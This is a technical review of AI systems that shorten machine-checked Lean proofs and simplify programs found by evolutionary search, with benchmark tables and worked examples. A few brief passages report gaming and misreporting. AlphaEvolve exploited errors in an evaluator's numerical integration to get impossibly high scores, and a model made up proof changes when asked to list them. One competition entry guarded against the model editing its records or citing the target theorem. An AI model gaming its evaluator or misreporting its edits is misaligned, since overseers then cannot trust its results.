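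In one of the paper's examples, the theorem is that a positive multiple of 1342 must be at least 6710 (5 × 1342) if its remainder on division by 13 is less than 3. The original proof has 126 tokens and rules out the smaller multiples one by one. The failed rewrite was only four lines long and relied mostly on `omega`. The repaired version is valid and has 93 tokens, but it restores most of what the rewrite had tried to remove, again going through the multiples one by one.

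### One proof from 1,097 tokens to 76

A problem from the 1968 Putnam competition asks for a proof that

```
22/7 − π = ∫₀¹ x⁴(1 − x)⁴ / (1 + x²) dx
```

Goedel-Prover-V2's shortest proof had 1,097 tokens. It established these main facts, several of them with further facts nested inside:

```
h₁   the integrand equals x⁶ − 4x⁵ + 5x⁴ − 4x² + 4 − 4/(1 + x²)
h₂   the integral splits into two, since both parts are continuous
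h₃   the integral of x⁶ − 4x⁵ + 5x⁴ − 4x² + 4 is 22/7
h₄   the integral of 4/(1 + x²) is π, since arctan 1 = π/4
```

After ProofOptimizer, the whole proof has 76 tokens when written out in full. Here `A` is short for the integrand and `B` for the other side of the equation in h₁:

```
simp_rw [show ∀ x : ℝ, A = B by
  intro x
  field_simp
  ring]
ring_nf
norm_num
<;> linarith [Real.pi_pos]
```

The first command rewrites the integrand by polynomial division and proves that the rewriting is correct. Automatic tactics then evaluate the integrals. The polynomial division is the one step that a reader is unlikely to guess, and it is now at the top instead of somewhere in a page of routine calculus. But the arctangent doesn't appear in the short proof, so the reader can no longer see where π comes from. The short proof is probably still the better one to read for someone who knows calculus.

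Other short proofs keep much less of the argument. One miniF2F problem gives three equations, 3a + b + c = −3, a + 3b + c = 9 and a + b + 3c = 19, and asks for a proof that abc = −56. The original takes 214 tokens to find that a = −4, b = 2 and c = 7, and multiplies them. The shortened proof has 11:

```
have : a = -4 := by linarith
subst_vars
nlinarith
```

Lean accepts this, but a reader never learns what b and c are. Gu and colleagues found that a significant number of the miniF2F proofs shrank further, to a single step that usually just calls an automatic tactic. The 87.9% reduction therefore includes many proofs that lost their visible argument as well as unnecessary steps.

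### Seed-Prover's contest proofs

The team also shortened Seed-Prover's four Lean proofs from the 2025 IMO. Three of them are longer than any of the practice proofs.

| Problem | Tokens before | Tokens after | Reduction | Seconds before | Seconds after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36,478 | 20,506 | 43.8% | 399.7 | 392.3 |
| 3 | 16,377 | 7,907 | 51.7% | 39.7 | 39.1 |
| 4 | 29,147 | 14,531 | 50.1% | 453.8 | 362.5 |
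| 5 | 8,658 | 4,002 | 53.8% | 61.0 | 33.7 |

The preprint's abstract gives the average reduction as 49% and the published version gives 50%. The mean is 49.9%, so the difference is only rounding.

These proofs were too long for the model to handle whole. Each consists of 14 to 88 theorems, so the team shortened the theorems one at a time. For each theorem, they also showed the model the statements of the other theorems that its proof uses. They ran about 15 to 20 rounds with up to 4,096 attempts per round, and gave more attempts to the theorems that were shrinking fastest. Finally, they reassembled the proofs and used SafeVerify to confirm that each one still matched the original specification.

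Each problem took about 3,000 hours of computing on an H100, a data-center GPU, or roughly four months on a single chip. Using that much computing may be reasonable for a famous result, but few people would do so for an ordinary proof.

The system kept every theorem's statement, so it could only shorten proofs, not merge similar lemmas or remove unnecessary ones. The token counts also exclude the statements, which may be long or redundant.

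The shortened proof of Problem 1 has 20,506 tokens, which is still 14 times as many as the average PutnamBench proof had before shortening. A reader who could not follow the original would probably not get much further with the shortened one.

### Training provers on shortened proofs

Shortened proofs may be useful even when nobody reads them, because other models can train on them. Gu and colleagues trained two copies of the same Lean model on proofs of the same problems, one on the original proofs and the other on shortened versions. The model trained on shortened proofs did about 2% better on miniF2F, counting a problem as solved if any of 32 attempts succeeded.

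The two models fit their training data about equally well. The one trained on the original proofs had occasional jumps in error, which the team suspects came from batches with extremely long proofs. A lower learning rate reduced the jumps but didn't improve the test score, so the jumps probably don't explain the difference in test scores.

### ImProver 2's preference pairs and replay buffer

Ahuja and colleagues wanted a method that would work for measures other than length. They trained a separate version of their model for each of three measures: the number of tactics, the number of outside theorems the proof names, and modularity. They started from a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model.

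Training uses preference pairs, each consisting of a better and a worse rewrite of the same proof. A rewrite is a winner if Lean accepts it and it improves the measure by more than a threshold, and a loser otherwise. Suppose a proof has ten tactics, the threshold is one tactic, and the model produces four rewrites. Three are valid, with six, eight and ten tactics, and one fails. The six-tactic and eight-tactic rewrites are winners. This gives five pairs, one ranking the six-tactic proof above the eight-tactic one and four ranking each winner above each loser. Expert iteration would have trained only on the six-tactic proof.

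The training minimizes a sum of two terms:

```
loss = L_DPO + α · L_NLL
```

The DPO (direct preference optimization) term rewards a larger gap in probability between the better proof and the worse one. Training on this term alone could make both proofs less likely, as long as the worse one's probability fell further. The NLL (negative log-likelihood) term prevents this by rewarding a high probability for the better proof. The number α sets the balance between the two terms.

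When a model trains repeatedly on its own latest output, that output can become narrower with each round. To counter this, the team keeps a replay buffer, a store of problems and rewrites from earlier rounds. A set share of the problems in each new round must be ones that the model has improved before. For these, the program can use the old rewrites alongside the new ones or in place of them. It also drops problems that the model improves too easily. When the team tuned the settings for the length measure, moderate amounts of replay tended to work well.

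### Showing the model what each step does

The text of a Lean proof doesn't show a human reader or a model what each tactic does to the goal, so ImProver 2 adds three kinds of information, together called the scaffold, to the model's prompt.

The most useful is a copy of the proof with the state after each tactic written in as a comment. For the earlier toy proof that a divides b × c whenever a divides b, it would start roughly like this:

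```
obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := h
-- hk : b = a * k
-- goal: a ∣ b * c
rw [hk]
-- goal: a ∣ a * k * c
```

The model also receives the statements of the definitions and theorems that the proof mentions by name, and a plain-language summary of the theorem and its proof. The untrained model wrote this summary beforehand. In tests, each kind of information improved results on the length measure, but most of the gain came from the proof states.

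Ahuja and colleagues tested the system on miniCTX-v2, a set of theorems from research-level Lean projects. The model made 16 attempts at each theorem, and the program kept the best. The figures below are average improvements per theorem, measured in tactics removed, effective spawned goals added, and named theorems removed.

| Version of the 7B model | Tactics | Modularity | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
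| Untrained, no scaffold | 0.118 | 0.003 | 0.050 |
| Untrained, with scaffold | 0.236 | 0.007 | 0.056 |
| After round 1 | 0.265 | 0.062 | 0.137 |
| After round 2 | 0.318 | 0.134 | 0.206 |
| After round 3 | 0.330 | 0.143 | 0.165 |
| After round 4 | 0.299 | 0.096 | – |

For length, the scaffold alone doubled the improvement and accounts for more than half of the total gain. It helped very little with modularity and named theorems, where nearly all the gain came from training, possibly because the model had already learned something about what shorter proofs look like but still had to learn what scores well on the other two measures.

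Training stopped helping after two or three rounds. The team thinks the model had learned the most common kinds of improvement by then, and that later rounds concentrated on narrower or noisier examples.

### Comparison with GPT-5

The team ran the same test on several versions of GPT-5. GPT-5-high is the full model with extended reasoning, and mini and nano are smaller versions. In each cell, the first number is the result without the scaffold and the second is the result with it.

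| Measure | ImProver 2 | GPT-5-high | GPT-5-chat | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tactics | – / 0.330 | 0.660 / 0.875 | 0.346 / 0.576 | 0.330 / 0.632 | 0.087 / 0.296 |
| Modularity | – / 0.143 | 0.120 / 0.183 | 0.118 / 0.153 | 0.109 / 0.123 | 0.065 / 0.069 |
| Named theorems | – / 0.206 | 0.208 / 0.315 | 0.046 / 0.087 | 0.203 / 0.267 | 0.106 / 0.108 |

ImProver 2 beats every version of GPT-5 on modularity and practically ties with the best of them on named theorems when only ImProver 2 has the scaffold. With the same scaffold, GPT-5-high clearly beats ImProver 2 on all three measures, and GPT-5-mini beats it on two. Ahuja and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that training can make a small model competitive in some settings. ImProver 2's main advantage is that a project can run it on its own machines, which matters if a whole library needs millions of attempts.

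The scaffold is arguably the more useful result, since anyone can add it to a model without training. It may help less with some kinds of proof, though. When Gu and colleagues added proof states to Gemini 2.5 Pro's prompts for their machine-written competition proofs, the reduction in proof length with 32 attempts rose by only about one percentage point.

### Bolder edits fail more often

After round 3, the model had shortened the proofs of about 12% of the theorems, by an average of 2.7 tactics each. The average reduction across all theorems was only 0.330 tactics because most proofs didn't change.

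Training the model to use fewer named theorems in its proofs made its rewrites riskier. The untrained model produced a valid proof for 75% of the theorems but an improved one for only 4%. After two rounds of training, it produced a valid proof for only 46% and an improved one for nearly 11%. There is a similar contrast between the trained model and GPT-5-nano, which had the highest rate of valid proofs on this measure, at 89%, but improved the proofs of only 6.5% of the theorems.

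The drop occurred only with this measure. The rate of valid proofs rose from 62% to 68% over three rounds of training for length, and hardly changed with training for modularity. To avoid a named theorem, the model often has to justify a step another way, which is presumably harder than compressing the steps it has.

Since a failed rewrite does no harm, the model that attempts bolder rewrites is the better one to use. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that an agent could recover some of the failures by reading Lean's error messages and trying again. Judging by ProofOptimizer's results with repair, the agent may put back what the rewrite removed unless it aims for an improved proof as well as a valid one.

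### Little left to shorten in mathlib

The savings varied widely between projects. HepLean, a library of high-energy physics, had the largest average reduction, at 1.283 tactics per theorem. Mathlib's was 0.016, or about one tactic for every 60 theorems. Its proofs had almost nothing left to remove because contributors already shorten them and reviewers check them.

One of the HepLean proofs splits into eight cases and simplifies each separately, with a long list of facts each time. The rewritten proof handles all eight with the same few commands, which reduces the count from 43 tactics to 24. Far fewer than 24 commands appear on the page, so the count presumably includes a command once for every case in which it runs. The mathematical strategy is the same, but a reader no longer has to compare eight nearly identical blocks to see whether they differ.

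The model did better in mathlib on the other two measures, with 0.306 fewer named theorems and 0.163 more spawned goals per theorem. The library's maintainers probably wouldn't welcome all of these changes. The earlier example in which two automatic tactics replaced names such as `and_comm` comes from mathlib, and Asher and Pellegrino's census showed that extra intermediate facts go against the library's usual style.

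### AlphaProof's contest proofs

Ahuja and colleagues also tried ImProver 2 on proofs that Google DeepMind's AI prover, AlphaProof, wrote for problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. They updated the proofs by hand to a newer version of Lean and allowed 64 attempts instead of 16.

The clearest success was Problem 2, which asks for all pairs of positive integers a and b for which the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a is the same for every large enough n. The only such pair is (1, 1). AlphaProof's proof first shows that a + b divides this common divisor, then that ab + 1 does. The rewritten proof omits the part about a + b, which cuts it from 80 tactics to 54 and spares the reader a long detour. A search that deleted steps and rechecked the proof might have found this shortening too.

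The results for Problem 6, which concerns a functional equation, were less impressive. When the model tried to reduce the number of named theorems, it got from 18 to 15, and the team calls the effect on this proof negligible. When it tried to increase modularity, the score rose from 0 to 3. This is a typical change, slightly reformatted:

```
-- before
suffices : ({J | ∃ k, u k + u (-k) = J}) ⊆ {0}

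-- after
suffices h_zero_image : ({J | ∃ k, u k + u (-k) = J}) ⊆ {0}
```

Both lines reduce the goal to the claim that u(k) + u(−k) is always 0, and the new version only gives the claim a name. Of the three named claims the team singles out, two were already in AlphaProof's proof without names. The third is a more substantial change because it separates out the proof that one particular function satisfies the equation, which the original had inside another step.

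Some of the new names help a reader find the main stages of the proof, but many others, such as `h_step_iv`, don't describe the mathematics. The code between the stages also still has AlphaProof's needless brackets and arrows.

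## Rewriting Lean proofs with a frozen language model

A frozen model is a language model used without changing its weights. Users instead work on the information in its prompt, the tools it can run, and the rule for choosing among its answers. This avoids the cost of training, and they can switch to a better model as soon as one comes out.

### ImProver

The first system of this kind for Lean was *ImProver* (Ahuja, Avigad and colleagues, 2025), which appeared as a preprint in 2024 and uses OpenAI's GPT-4o. When the researchers simply asked GPT-4o to shorten proofs, it returned a valid proof for 26% of the theorems and a shorter one for only 8%, so they added several kinds of help.

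As in ImProver 2, a program first writes the proof states into the proof as comments. The team calls this Chain-of-States. A search then adds ten example rewrites for the chosen measure, passages from a Lean handbook, and related theorems from mathlib.

The model makes three attempts, and the program keeps the best one (best-of-n sampling, with n = 3). The program ranks valid proofs above invalid ones, valid proofs by score, and invalid proofs by how few errors they have. It then sends the best attempt back to the model with Lean's error messages. The cycle runs five times, for 15 attempts in all.

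The table compares ImProver with GPT-4o alone. Length is the average percentage of tactics removed. Declarative structure is the share of a proof's tactics that are `have` steps with a stated claim, and the table gives the average gain in percentage points.

| Proofs | Length, GPT-4o | Length, ImProver | Structure, GPT-4o | Structure, ImProver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook exercises (72) | 6.3% | 30.5% | 4.2 | 13.5 |
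| Olympiad problems (26) | 2.8% | 18.9% | 0.4 | 5.7 |
| Mathlib (43) | 0.0% | 6.2% | 0.0 | 4.6 |

Much of this advantage probably comes from making more attempts. In tests on textbook exercises, GPT-4o, when given proof states and examples, removed 9% of the tactics in one attempt, 20% with the best of three and 24% with the best of 15. The team used different subsets of the exercises for some of these tests, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

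Proof states were more useful for structure than for length. Removing them from the full system cut the gain in structure from 16.7 points to 9.2 on a sample of 32 theorems, while adding them to plain GPT-4o improved the length reduction by about one point at most. This makes sense because a model can copy intermediate facts from the proof state.

One of ImProver's best rewrites is a proof that if every x has exactly one partner and partnership is mutual, then the partner of x's partner is x. ImProver cut the proof from 12 tactics to six by moving the proofs of three named facts into the steps that used them. The argument is the same, but the shorter proof omits the line `x = w`, which showed readers what the last few steps were for.

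The structure score is easier to inflate. A short proof about additive functions had no `have` steps among its four tactics. ImProver's version has four among 11, including these two:

```
have linear_property : ∀ a, f a = g a := by
  intro a
  rfl
have f_eq_g : f a = g a := linear_property a
```

The second fact repeats the first for a particular a, and the other two `have` steps are related in the same way. ImProver 2's modularity score would not count either copy because each has a one-step proof.

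### Building a bank of 9,237 strategies

Lean Refactor, from May 2026, gives a frozen model written advice on how to shorten proofs. Lu and colleagues produced this advice automatically:

1. They collected theorem statements from two sets of competition problems, mathlib and a synthetic dataset, and removed any that were too close to their test problems.
2. Two models wrote proofs for the statements that had none. If several proofs of a theorem were valid, the team kept the longest.
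3. The open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B shortened proofs of more than 50 tokens and padded out those of fewer than 50. Lean checked the results, which gave over 200,000 pairs of long and short proofs.
4. The same model listed the changes within each pair and gave the line numbers in the long proof where each change applied. Without the line numbers, it often made up changes.
5. A language model rejected faulty entries, and a program merged duplicates with a language model's help. This reduced 481,567 extracted strategies to 9,237.

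Each entry has a title, a description, a note on when to apply it, step-by-step instructions, a before-and-after example, and a rough estimate of how much the advice shortens a proof. It also gives the median change in compile time and lists which of four Lean versions accepted all the short proofs behind the entry. A user who wants faster proofs can rank the advice by compile time, and a user with an older Lean version can filter out entries that may not work in it.

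The bank still contains mistakes. In one of the two entries printed in the paper, the hypothesis is that a number a satisfies P(a, y) for every y, and the goal is to find an x that satisfies P(x, y − k) for every y. The entry's advice is to use a + k, but a itself works and a + k may not (for instance, if P(x, y) means that x = 0). Such advice can waste model calls, but Lean still has to accept the result.

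### One rewrite, step by step

Lu and colleagues don't print the log of a complete run, but the other published entry shows a rewrite that the system could make. The proof shows that a product of two 2 × 2 matrices equals a third matrix. Here is a shortened version with new names:

```
-- before
intro X
have top_left : (M * X) 0 0 = a := by simp [Matrix.mul_apply]
have top_right : (M * X) 0 1 = b := by simp [Matrix.mul_apply]
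have low_left : (M * X) 1 0 = c := by simp [Matrix.mul_apply]
have low_right : (M * X) 1 1 = d := by simp [Matrix.mul_apply]
have whole : M * X = M2 := by
  ext row col
  fin_cases row <;> fin_cases col <;>
    simp [top_left, top_right, low_left, low_right]
exact whole

-- after
intro X
ext row col
fin_cases row <;> fin_cases col <;>
  simp [Matrix.mul_apply, Matrix.of_apply, Fin.sum_univ_two]
```

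First, the retriever cuts the proof into overlapping pieces of 5, 10 and 20 lines and searches for entries whose "when to apply" note fits each piece. The four similar `have` lines should match this entry, which is for matrix equalities proved one position at a time. The retriever is a separate 8-billion-parameter model that Lu and colleagues trained on 639,090 examples, so only the model that rewrites the proofs is frozen.

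The planner is the frozen model prompted to write a plan. It reads the whole proof, the retrieved advice and a record of earlier attempts, and returns a list of changes with line numbers. Here it might propose replacing everything after the first line with a single case split.

The refactorer is the same model with a different prompt. It makes one planned change and returns the complete proof, which Lean then compiles. If compilation fails, the debugger, again the same model, gets up to three attempts to fix the error. For example, if `simp` leaves some arithmetic unfinished, adding `ring` might be enough. The debugger's prompt includes an instruction not to revert to the original proof. Reverting to the original was the main weakness of the repairs in ProofOptimizer's experiments.

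If the new proof is valid and shorter, the system keeps it, retrieves new advice and makes a new plan. Otherwise it tries the next change on the list. It stops when the planner suggests no more changes, the proof is down to five tokens, or the system reaches its limit of 30 model calls.

This rewrite also helps the reader. The four entries it no longer states separately are presumably visible in the matrix `M2`, and the new proof shows directly that the same calculation works for each.

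### Planning helps more than retrieved advice

The table shows the average reduction in proof length, measured in tokens, with Gemini 3 Flash as the frozen model. The first three data columns cover machine-written competition proofs. The other four cover human-written proofs from Terence Tao's Lean companion to his analysis textbook, the Fermat's Last Theorem project (FLT), a project on the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture (PFR), and PhysLean.

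| Version | miniF2F | Putnam-Bench | Putnam 2025 | Analysis | FLT | PFR | PhysLean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No planner, no advice | 79.4% | 37.0% | 63.9% | 12.1% | 11.4% | 7.9% | 10.9% |
| No planner, with advice | 79.8% | 41.2% | 68.2% | 17.2% | 12.4% | 8.7% | 10.8% |
| Planner, no advice | 83.4% | 62.0% | 75.2% | 26.5% | 19.7% | 18.8% | 18.7% |
| Planner, random advice | 83.7% | 59.4% | 74.3% | 24.5% | 21.5% | 18.9% | 23.2% |
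| Full system | 88.4% | 70.4% | 79.3% | 33.5% | 23.6% | 20.4% | 27.7% |

The planner contributes more than the strategy bank on every benchmark, although Lu and colleagues emphasize the bank. On PutnamBench, adding the planner to a system with advice raises the reduction by 29 percentage points, while adding advice to a system with the planner raises it by 8. Without a planner, the model works on a long proof all at once and gets stuck fixing errors.

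The advice helps, and well-chosen advice beats random advice in every column. On PFR, where the sample is only 45 proofs, the difference is too small to mean much. On PhysLean, random advice brought half the benefit of the full bank, so part of the gain there may come from having any suggestions at all.

The four samples of human-written proofs were chosen to include many long ones. Where a project had enough long proofs, 30 of the 45 sampled from it had at least 500 tokens, while the median in human-reviewed libraries is 10 to 17 tokens. The reductions of 20% to 34% therefore can't be taken as estimates for whole projects.

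### Claude Code and ProofOptimizer as rivals

A user could ask a general coding agent to shorten the proof instead of using this system. Lu and colleagues compared the system with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using the Claude Haiku 4.5 model and the same dollar budget for both.

| System | PutnamBench | Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with feedback from Lean | 33.7% | 7.9% |
| Same, plus Lean instructions | 33.3% | 8.8% |
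| Same, plus access to the strategy bank | 34.9% | 10.1% |
| Lean Refactor, no planner or advice | 36.9% | 10.9% |
| Lean Refactor, planner but no advice | 48.8% | 18.3% |
| Lean Refactor, full system | 51.4% | 21.1% |

Claude Code did about as well as Lean Refactor did with neither its planner nor its advice. Cameron Freer's Lean instructions made little difference. Access to the bank added less than 2 points, possibly because Claude Code had to decide for itself when to look something up. Claude Code was running one of Anthropic's smaller models, from October 2025, and a stronger one may need less help with planning.

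Lean Refactor also beats ProofOptimizer's published results, by 88.4% to 87.9% on miniF2F and by 70.4% to 57.2% on PutnamBench. The two systems shortened the same proofs, but ProofOptimizer sampled 2,432 attempts per proof from a 7-billion-parameter model, while Lean Refactor made 30 calls to a much more capable model. Lean Refactor's pseudocode counts rounds of planning instead of calls, so the number of calls could exceed 30. ProofOptimizer's weights are not public, so Lu and colleagues couldn't run both methods with the same model or budget.

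Lean Refactor reaches 62.0% on PutnamBench without any advice from the bank, so the bank isn't needed to explain the lead there. A better base model could account for much of the difference between the two systems.

### Which proofs survive new Lean releases

When Lu and colleagues compiled their Lean 4.19 proofs with Lean 4.29, the shortened proofs did better on miniF2F and the originals did better on PutnamBench. The counts for the releases in between, out of 194 miniF2F proofs and 75 PutnamBench proofs, help explain this difference.

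| Lean version | miniF2F, shortened | miniF2F, original | PutnamBench, shortened | PutnamBench, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.22 | 189 | 187 | 64 | 64 |
| 4.23 | 175 | 151 | 51 | 61 |
| 4.29 | 166 | 140 | 43 | 52 |

Nearly all of the difference appeared in one release, 4.23. On miniF2F it broke 36 original proofs and 14 shortened ones, and on PutnamBench it broke three originals and 13 shortened ones. In later releases, original and shortened proofs failed at similar rates. The results therefore mostly reflect which tactics and theorem names one release happened to affect, and another release could easily have the opposite effect. ProofOptimizer's shortened proofs did almost as well as Lean Refactor's, with 161 surviving on miniF2F and 42 on PutnamBench.

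Lu and colleagues also tested whether version-filtered advice helps when the model has to write for an older release. Across three releases and two models, filtering gave the largest length reduction in four of the six cases, with a lead of 0.6 to 2.5 points. The choice of model mattered much more. Gemini 3 Flash removed 55% to 63% of the tokens, while the small open-weight GPT-OSS-20B removed 27% to 30%.

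### Coding agents in the Lean Refactor Arena

By November 2026, several teams had built proof shorteners around newer coding agents and models for Lean Refactor Arena, a competition at a NeurIPS workshop. The organizers looked for proofs well over 30 lines long, because shorter ones leave little to remove, and the final set has 60 theorems. The score is the average of three percentages: the reduction in tokens, the reduction in heartbeats, and the share of the required Lean versions that accept the proof. An unchanged proof scores 33.33.

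The winning entry in the open-source track used an open-weight Qwen model inside OpenAI's Codex. Milikic, Đurić and Kunčak (2026), in *Verified Proof Refactoring with Codex and Qwen*, gave the model tools to search Lean's libraries, see the goals at any step, find the slowest tactics and test a rewrite. The prompt contained the same five general strategies for every theorem. A separate program kept the best proof and stored the records where the model couldn't change them. It also never checked a proof in a context where the target theorem was already available, because the model could then have proved the theorem by citing it.

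The model ran for almost 48 hours on four GPUs and scored 82.07 by the team's own measurements. A cleanup program that deletes steps, trims lists of facts and tries simple substitutions then improved 28 of the 60 proofs, but raised the average score only to 82.18. All the proofs passed on every required version, so the reductions in length and heartbeats averaged about 73%.

*Compile-Gated Lean Proof Refactoring with Enterprise Agent Practices* (Cheng, 2026) describes an entry in the track for commercial models, which capped spending at $3 per theorem. Two GPT-6.1 models did most of the rewriting, and Gemini 4 Argon reviewed the results. The entry cut tokens by 77% and heartbeats by 82%. It came eighth with a score of 86.31, compared with a top score of 92.57.

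Cheng reports that a program that calls no model raised the average score by 9.38 points before the first model edit, more than a sixth of the total gain. Spending averaged $1.08 per theorem by the time about nine-tenths of the gain had been reached, and $2.77 by the end. Cheng also turned many of the lessons from earlier runs into fixed rewriting rules, having found that models seldom acted on written advice.

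Some of those rules make proofs harder to read. One replaces the named parts of a fact `t` with expressions like `t.2.1`, which refers to a part directly and counts as a single token. Another lets the proof use names that Lean generates, presumably to save the tokens needed to introduce names. Both rules make sense for the competition, but someone who wants a readable proof should turn them off.

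### Asking an agent for better structure

*Proof-Refactor* (2026) describes a system that uses Claude Code to reorganize a proof. The system selects fragments that could stand alone, designs helper lemmas, proves them, and repairs the main proof to use them. In one published example, it turns an 86-line proof into 52 lines with two reusable helpers.

A language model scored the results for structure, the quality of the helpers' statements, choice of tactics, reuse and readability. According to the project's web page, *Proof-Refactor Paper*, the system averaged 4.27 on 12 Putnam 2025 problems, and Claude Code with ordinary Lean tools and instructions averaged 3.96. On 96 PutnamBench problems, the averages were 4.19 and 3.75. The system removed 4.5% of the words from the Putnam 2025 proofs and Claude Code removed 8.3%, so the set of proofs with the higher average score was also the longer one.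 The result is promising, but a language model's rating of readability is another proxy.

### When a frozen model is the better choice

A frozen model is the better choice for a modest number of long proofs, or when the goal is likely to change. A user can ask for fewer heartbeats or better structure by changing the prompt, the advice or the rule for accepting a rewrite, whereas ImProver 2 needed a separately trained model for each of its three measures. A frozen model also avoids the expense of preparing training data, but Lean Refactor still used about 10,000 GPU-hours and $5,000 in model fees to build its bank and run its experiments, mostly for the bank.

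Training a model makes more sense when there are very many proofs to shorten. At Cheng's average cost, shortening 100,000 proofs would cost $277,000, and most would probably be too short to justify the expense. Ahuja and colleagues make this argument for ImProver 2, which a project can run on its own machines. Milikic and colleagues' entry shows that a project can now run a model locally without training it, but their search took about three GPU-hours per proof.

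None of these studies compares a trained and a frozen version of the same strong model at equal cost. For someone with a few dozen long proofs, the Arena results favor running the linter and other rule-based cleanup first, then giving a strong frozen model about a dollar's worth of attempts on each proof. Spending more than that brought little further improvement in Cheng's runs.

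## Refactoring programs found by evolutionary search

Genetic programming starts from a population of random programs, runs each one on some test cases, and makes new programs by altering and recombining those with the best scores. The resulting programs usually contain unnecessary code. Removing it after the search is riskier than shortening a machine-written proof, because an evaluator tests the shortened program on only some inputs.

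### Why evolved programs collect idle code

Bloat is growth in a program's size without a matching gain in its score. One common explanation is that a random change to code that affects the result usually lowers the score, while a change to idle code leaves the score the same. A program with a lot of idle code therefore has more offspring that keep its score, and they inherit the idle code.

*Improving Generalization of Evolved Programs through Automatic Simplification* (Helmuth, McPhee and colleagues, 2017) describes three kinds of unnecessary code in Push, a language designed for evolved programs. Push keeps its data on stacks, and an instruction takes its inputs from the top of a stack.

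- Some instructions do nothing because the stack doesn't hold the inputs they need.
- Others compute a value that has no effect on the final result.
- Some only have to be present. A program may use the number of instructions still waiting to run as a constant, so it doesn't matter what those instructions are.

The evolved Push programs were often more than twice as long as necessary, but Helmuth and colleagues hesitate to call this bloat because Push programs don't generally grow over time. In *Effective Simplification of Evolved Push Programs Using a Simple, Stochastic Hill-climber*, Spector and Helmuth (2014) point out that unnecessary code makes a program harder for its users to interpret and maintain.

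An idle instruction can become useful later in the search if a change earlier in the program supplies its missing input, which is a reason to delete nothing until the search is over. The main alternative is to limit or simplify the code during the search. *A Survey on Techniques of Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming Solutions* (2012) warns that simplifying during the search can make the search settle too early on a mediocre solution. However, *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025) reports that simplifying during the search often led to better solutions.

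### How FunSearch and AlphaEvolve write code

Google DeepMind's FunSearch and its successor AlphaEvolve replace the random alterations with a language model. In each cycle, the model receives some of the better programs and writes variations on them, and the evaluator runs and scores the new programs. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, reproduce a comparison of the two systems, which includes these differences:

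| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What evolves | One Python function | A whole file, in any language |
| Length of the evolved code | Up to 10–20 lines | Up to hundreds of lines |
| Programs the model writes | Millions | Thousands |
| Time to evaluate a program | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many processors |

A person can read a FunSearch function in one sitting, but a file of several hundred lines may need simplifying first.

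Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve in two modes. In search mode, each evolved program is a search method that has a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best mathematical object found so far. The final object often comes from a series of these programs, each specialized for one stage, and the team says the programs are hard to interpret. In generalizer mode, a program must construct a good object for any size n, and its score is averaged over many values of n. Such a program has to contain some kind of general rule, so it is more useful to read.

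### What an unchanged score guarantees

Suppose a search is looking for a program that doubles a number, the evaluator tries the inputs 1 to 100, and the search returns this:

```
def double(x):
    y = 3 * x
    if x > 1000:
        return 0
    return x + x
```

Deleting the line that sets `y` changes nothing, because the program never uses `y`. Deleting the `if` and the line below it changes the output for 1,001 from 0 to 2,002. This is an improvement, but the evaluator can't detect that, and it would also accept a version that returned 0 for every input above 500.

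An unchanged score is therefore the weakest guarantee. If the score is an average, two programs can get the same score with different outputs on the same tests, so it's better to compare the results test by test. Errors in the evaluator can also make the score wrong. On one problem about integrals, AlphaEvolve kept proposing highly irregular functions that got impossibly high scores by exploiting errors in the evaluator's numerical integration. A simplified version with the same score could well rely on the same errors.

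Georgiev and colleagues give an example of good scores that don't carry over to other inputs. Problem 6 of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad is to find the fewest rectangular tiles that cover an n × n grid except for exactly one square in each row and column. For n = 36, an easy construction takes 70 tiles (2n − 2 in general), but the minimum is 45. The team asked for a program that works for every n but scored it only on perfect squares. AlphaEvolve found programs that were optimal for all perfect squares, but the one the team ran on other values of n was only sometimes optimal. Anyone who simplified that program and checked it only with the original evaluator could change its behavior on most values of n without noticing.

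A stronger check is to compare the outputs of the old and new programs on inputs that the search didn't use. The original program supplies the expected outputs, so a computer can generate thousands of new inputs without anyone knowing the right answers. This method, called differential fuzzing, can still miss rare cases. It also doesn't show that either program is correct, which takes held-out tests with known answers.

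The strongest guarantee is a proof that both programs behave the same on every input. No procedure can decide this for every pair of programs, but proofs are possible for restricted kinds, such as algebraic formulas.

Any such proof depends on what counts as behavior. *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (2026) defines behavior as anything that code using the program can observe, including whether the program stops with an error. In one example, a Java program prints "ok". A refactoring moves part of the code into a separate method and passes it `x[0]`, the first item of a list. Java now looks up `x[0]` before the method starts, and the program crashes because the list has no such item.

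None of this matters much when the program was needed only to find one object that can be checked separately. For example, AlphaEvolve found a way to place 593 equal spheres in 11-dimensional space so that they all touch a central one without overlapping, one more than the previous record. Checking the result takes only the list of positions and a short argument that rounding errors don't invalidate it, so the record would stand even if someone rewrote the search program badly or deleted it.

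### Random deletion with retesting

Helmuth and colleagues simplify a Push program by deleting random pieces. In the simplest version of their method, each step has an 80% chance of deleting one or two pieces (an instruction, a constant or a block in parentheses) and a 20% chance of removing only a pair of parentheses. The computer runs the shorter program on all the training cases and keeps the change only if the error on each case is the same as before. It repeats this step 10,000 times. The method can get stuck at a program from which no single deletion works, as can delta debugging, which tries blocks in a fixed order.

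To help the search escape, other versions switch instructions off without deleting them and occasionally switch one back on. Some can also replace an instruction with one that does nothing, which helps when the program only needs a placeholder there.

The team tested five versions of the simplification method on 899 evolved programs for 24 problems, mostly from introductory programming courses. Every program passed all its training cases. They simplified each program 100 times with each version and ran the results on test cases that the search had never used. On most problems, the average program shrank to half its original length or less.

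| | Simplified program fails unseen tests | Simplified program passes |
|---|---|---|
| Original fails unseen tests | 102,617 | 53,787 |
| Original passes | 3,735 | 289,265 |

The share of programs that passed all the unseen tests rose from 65% to 76% after simplification. Simplification repaired faulty programs in about a third of attempts and broke good ones in only 1.3%.

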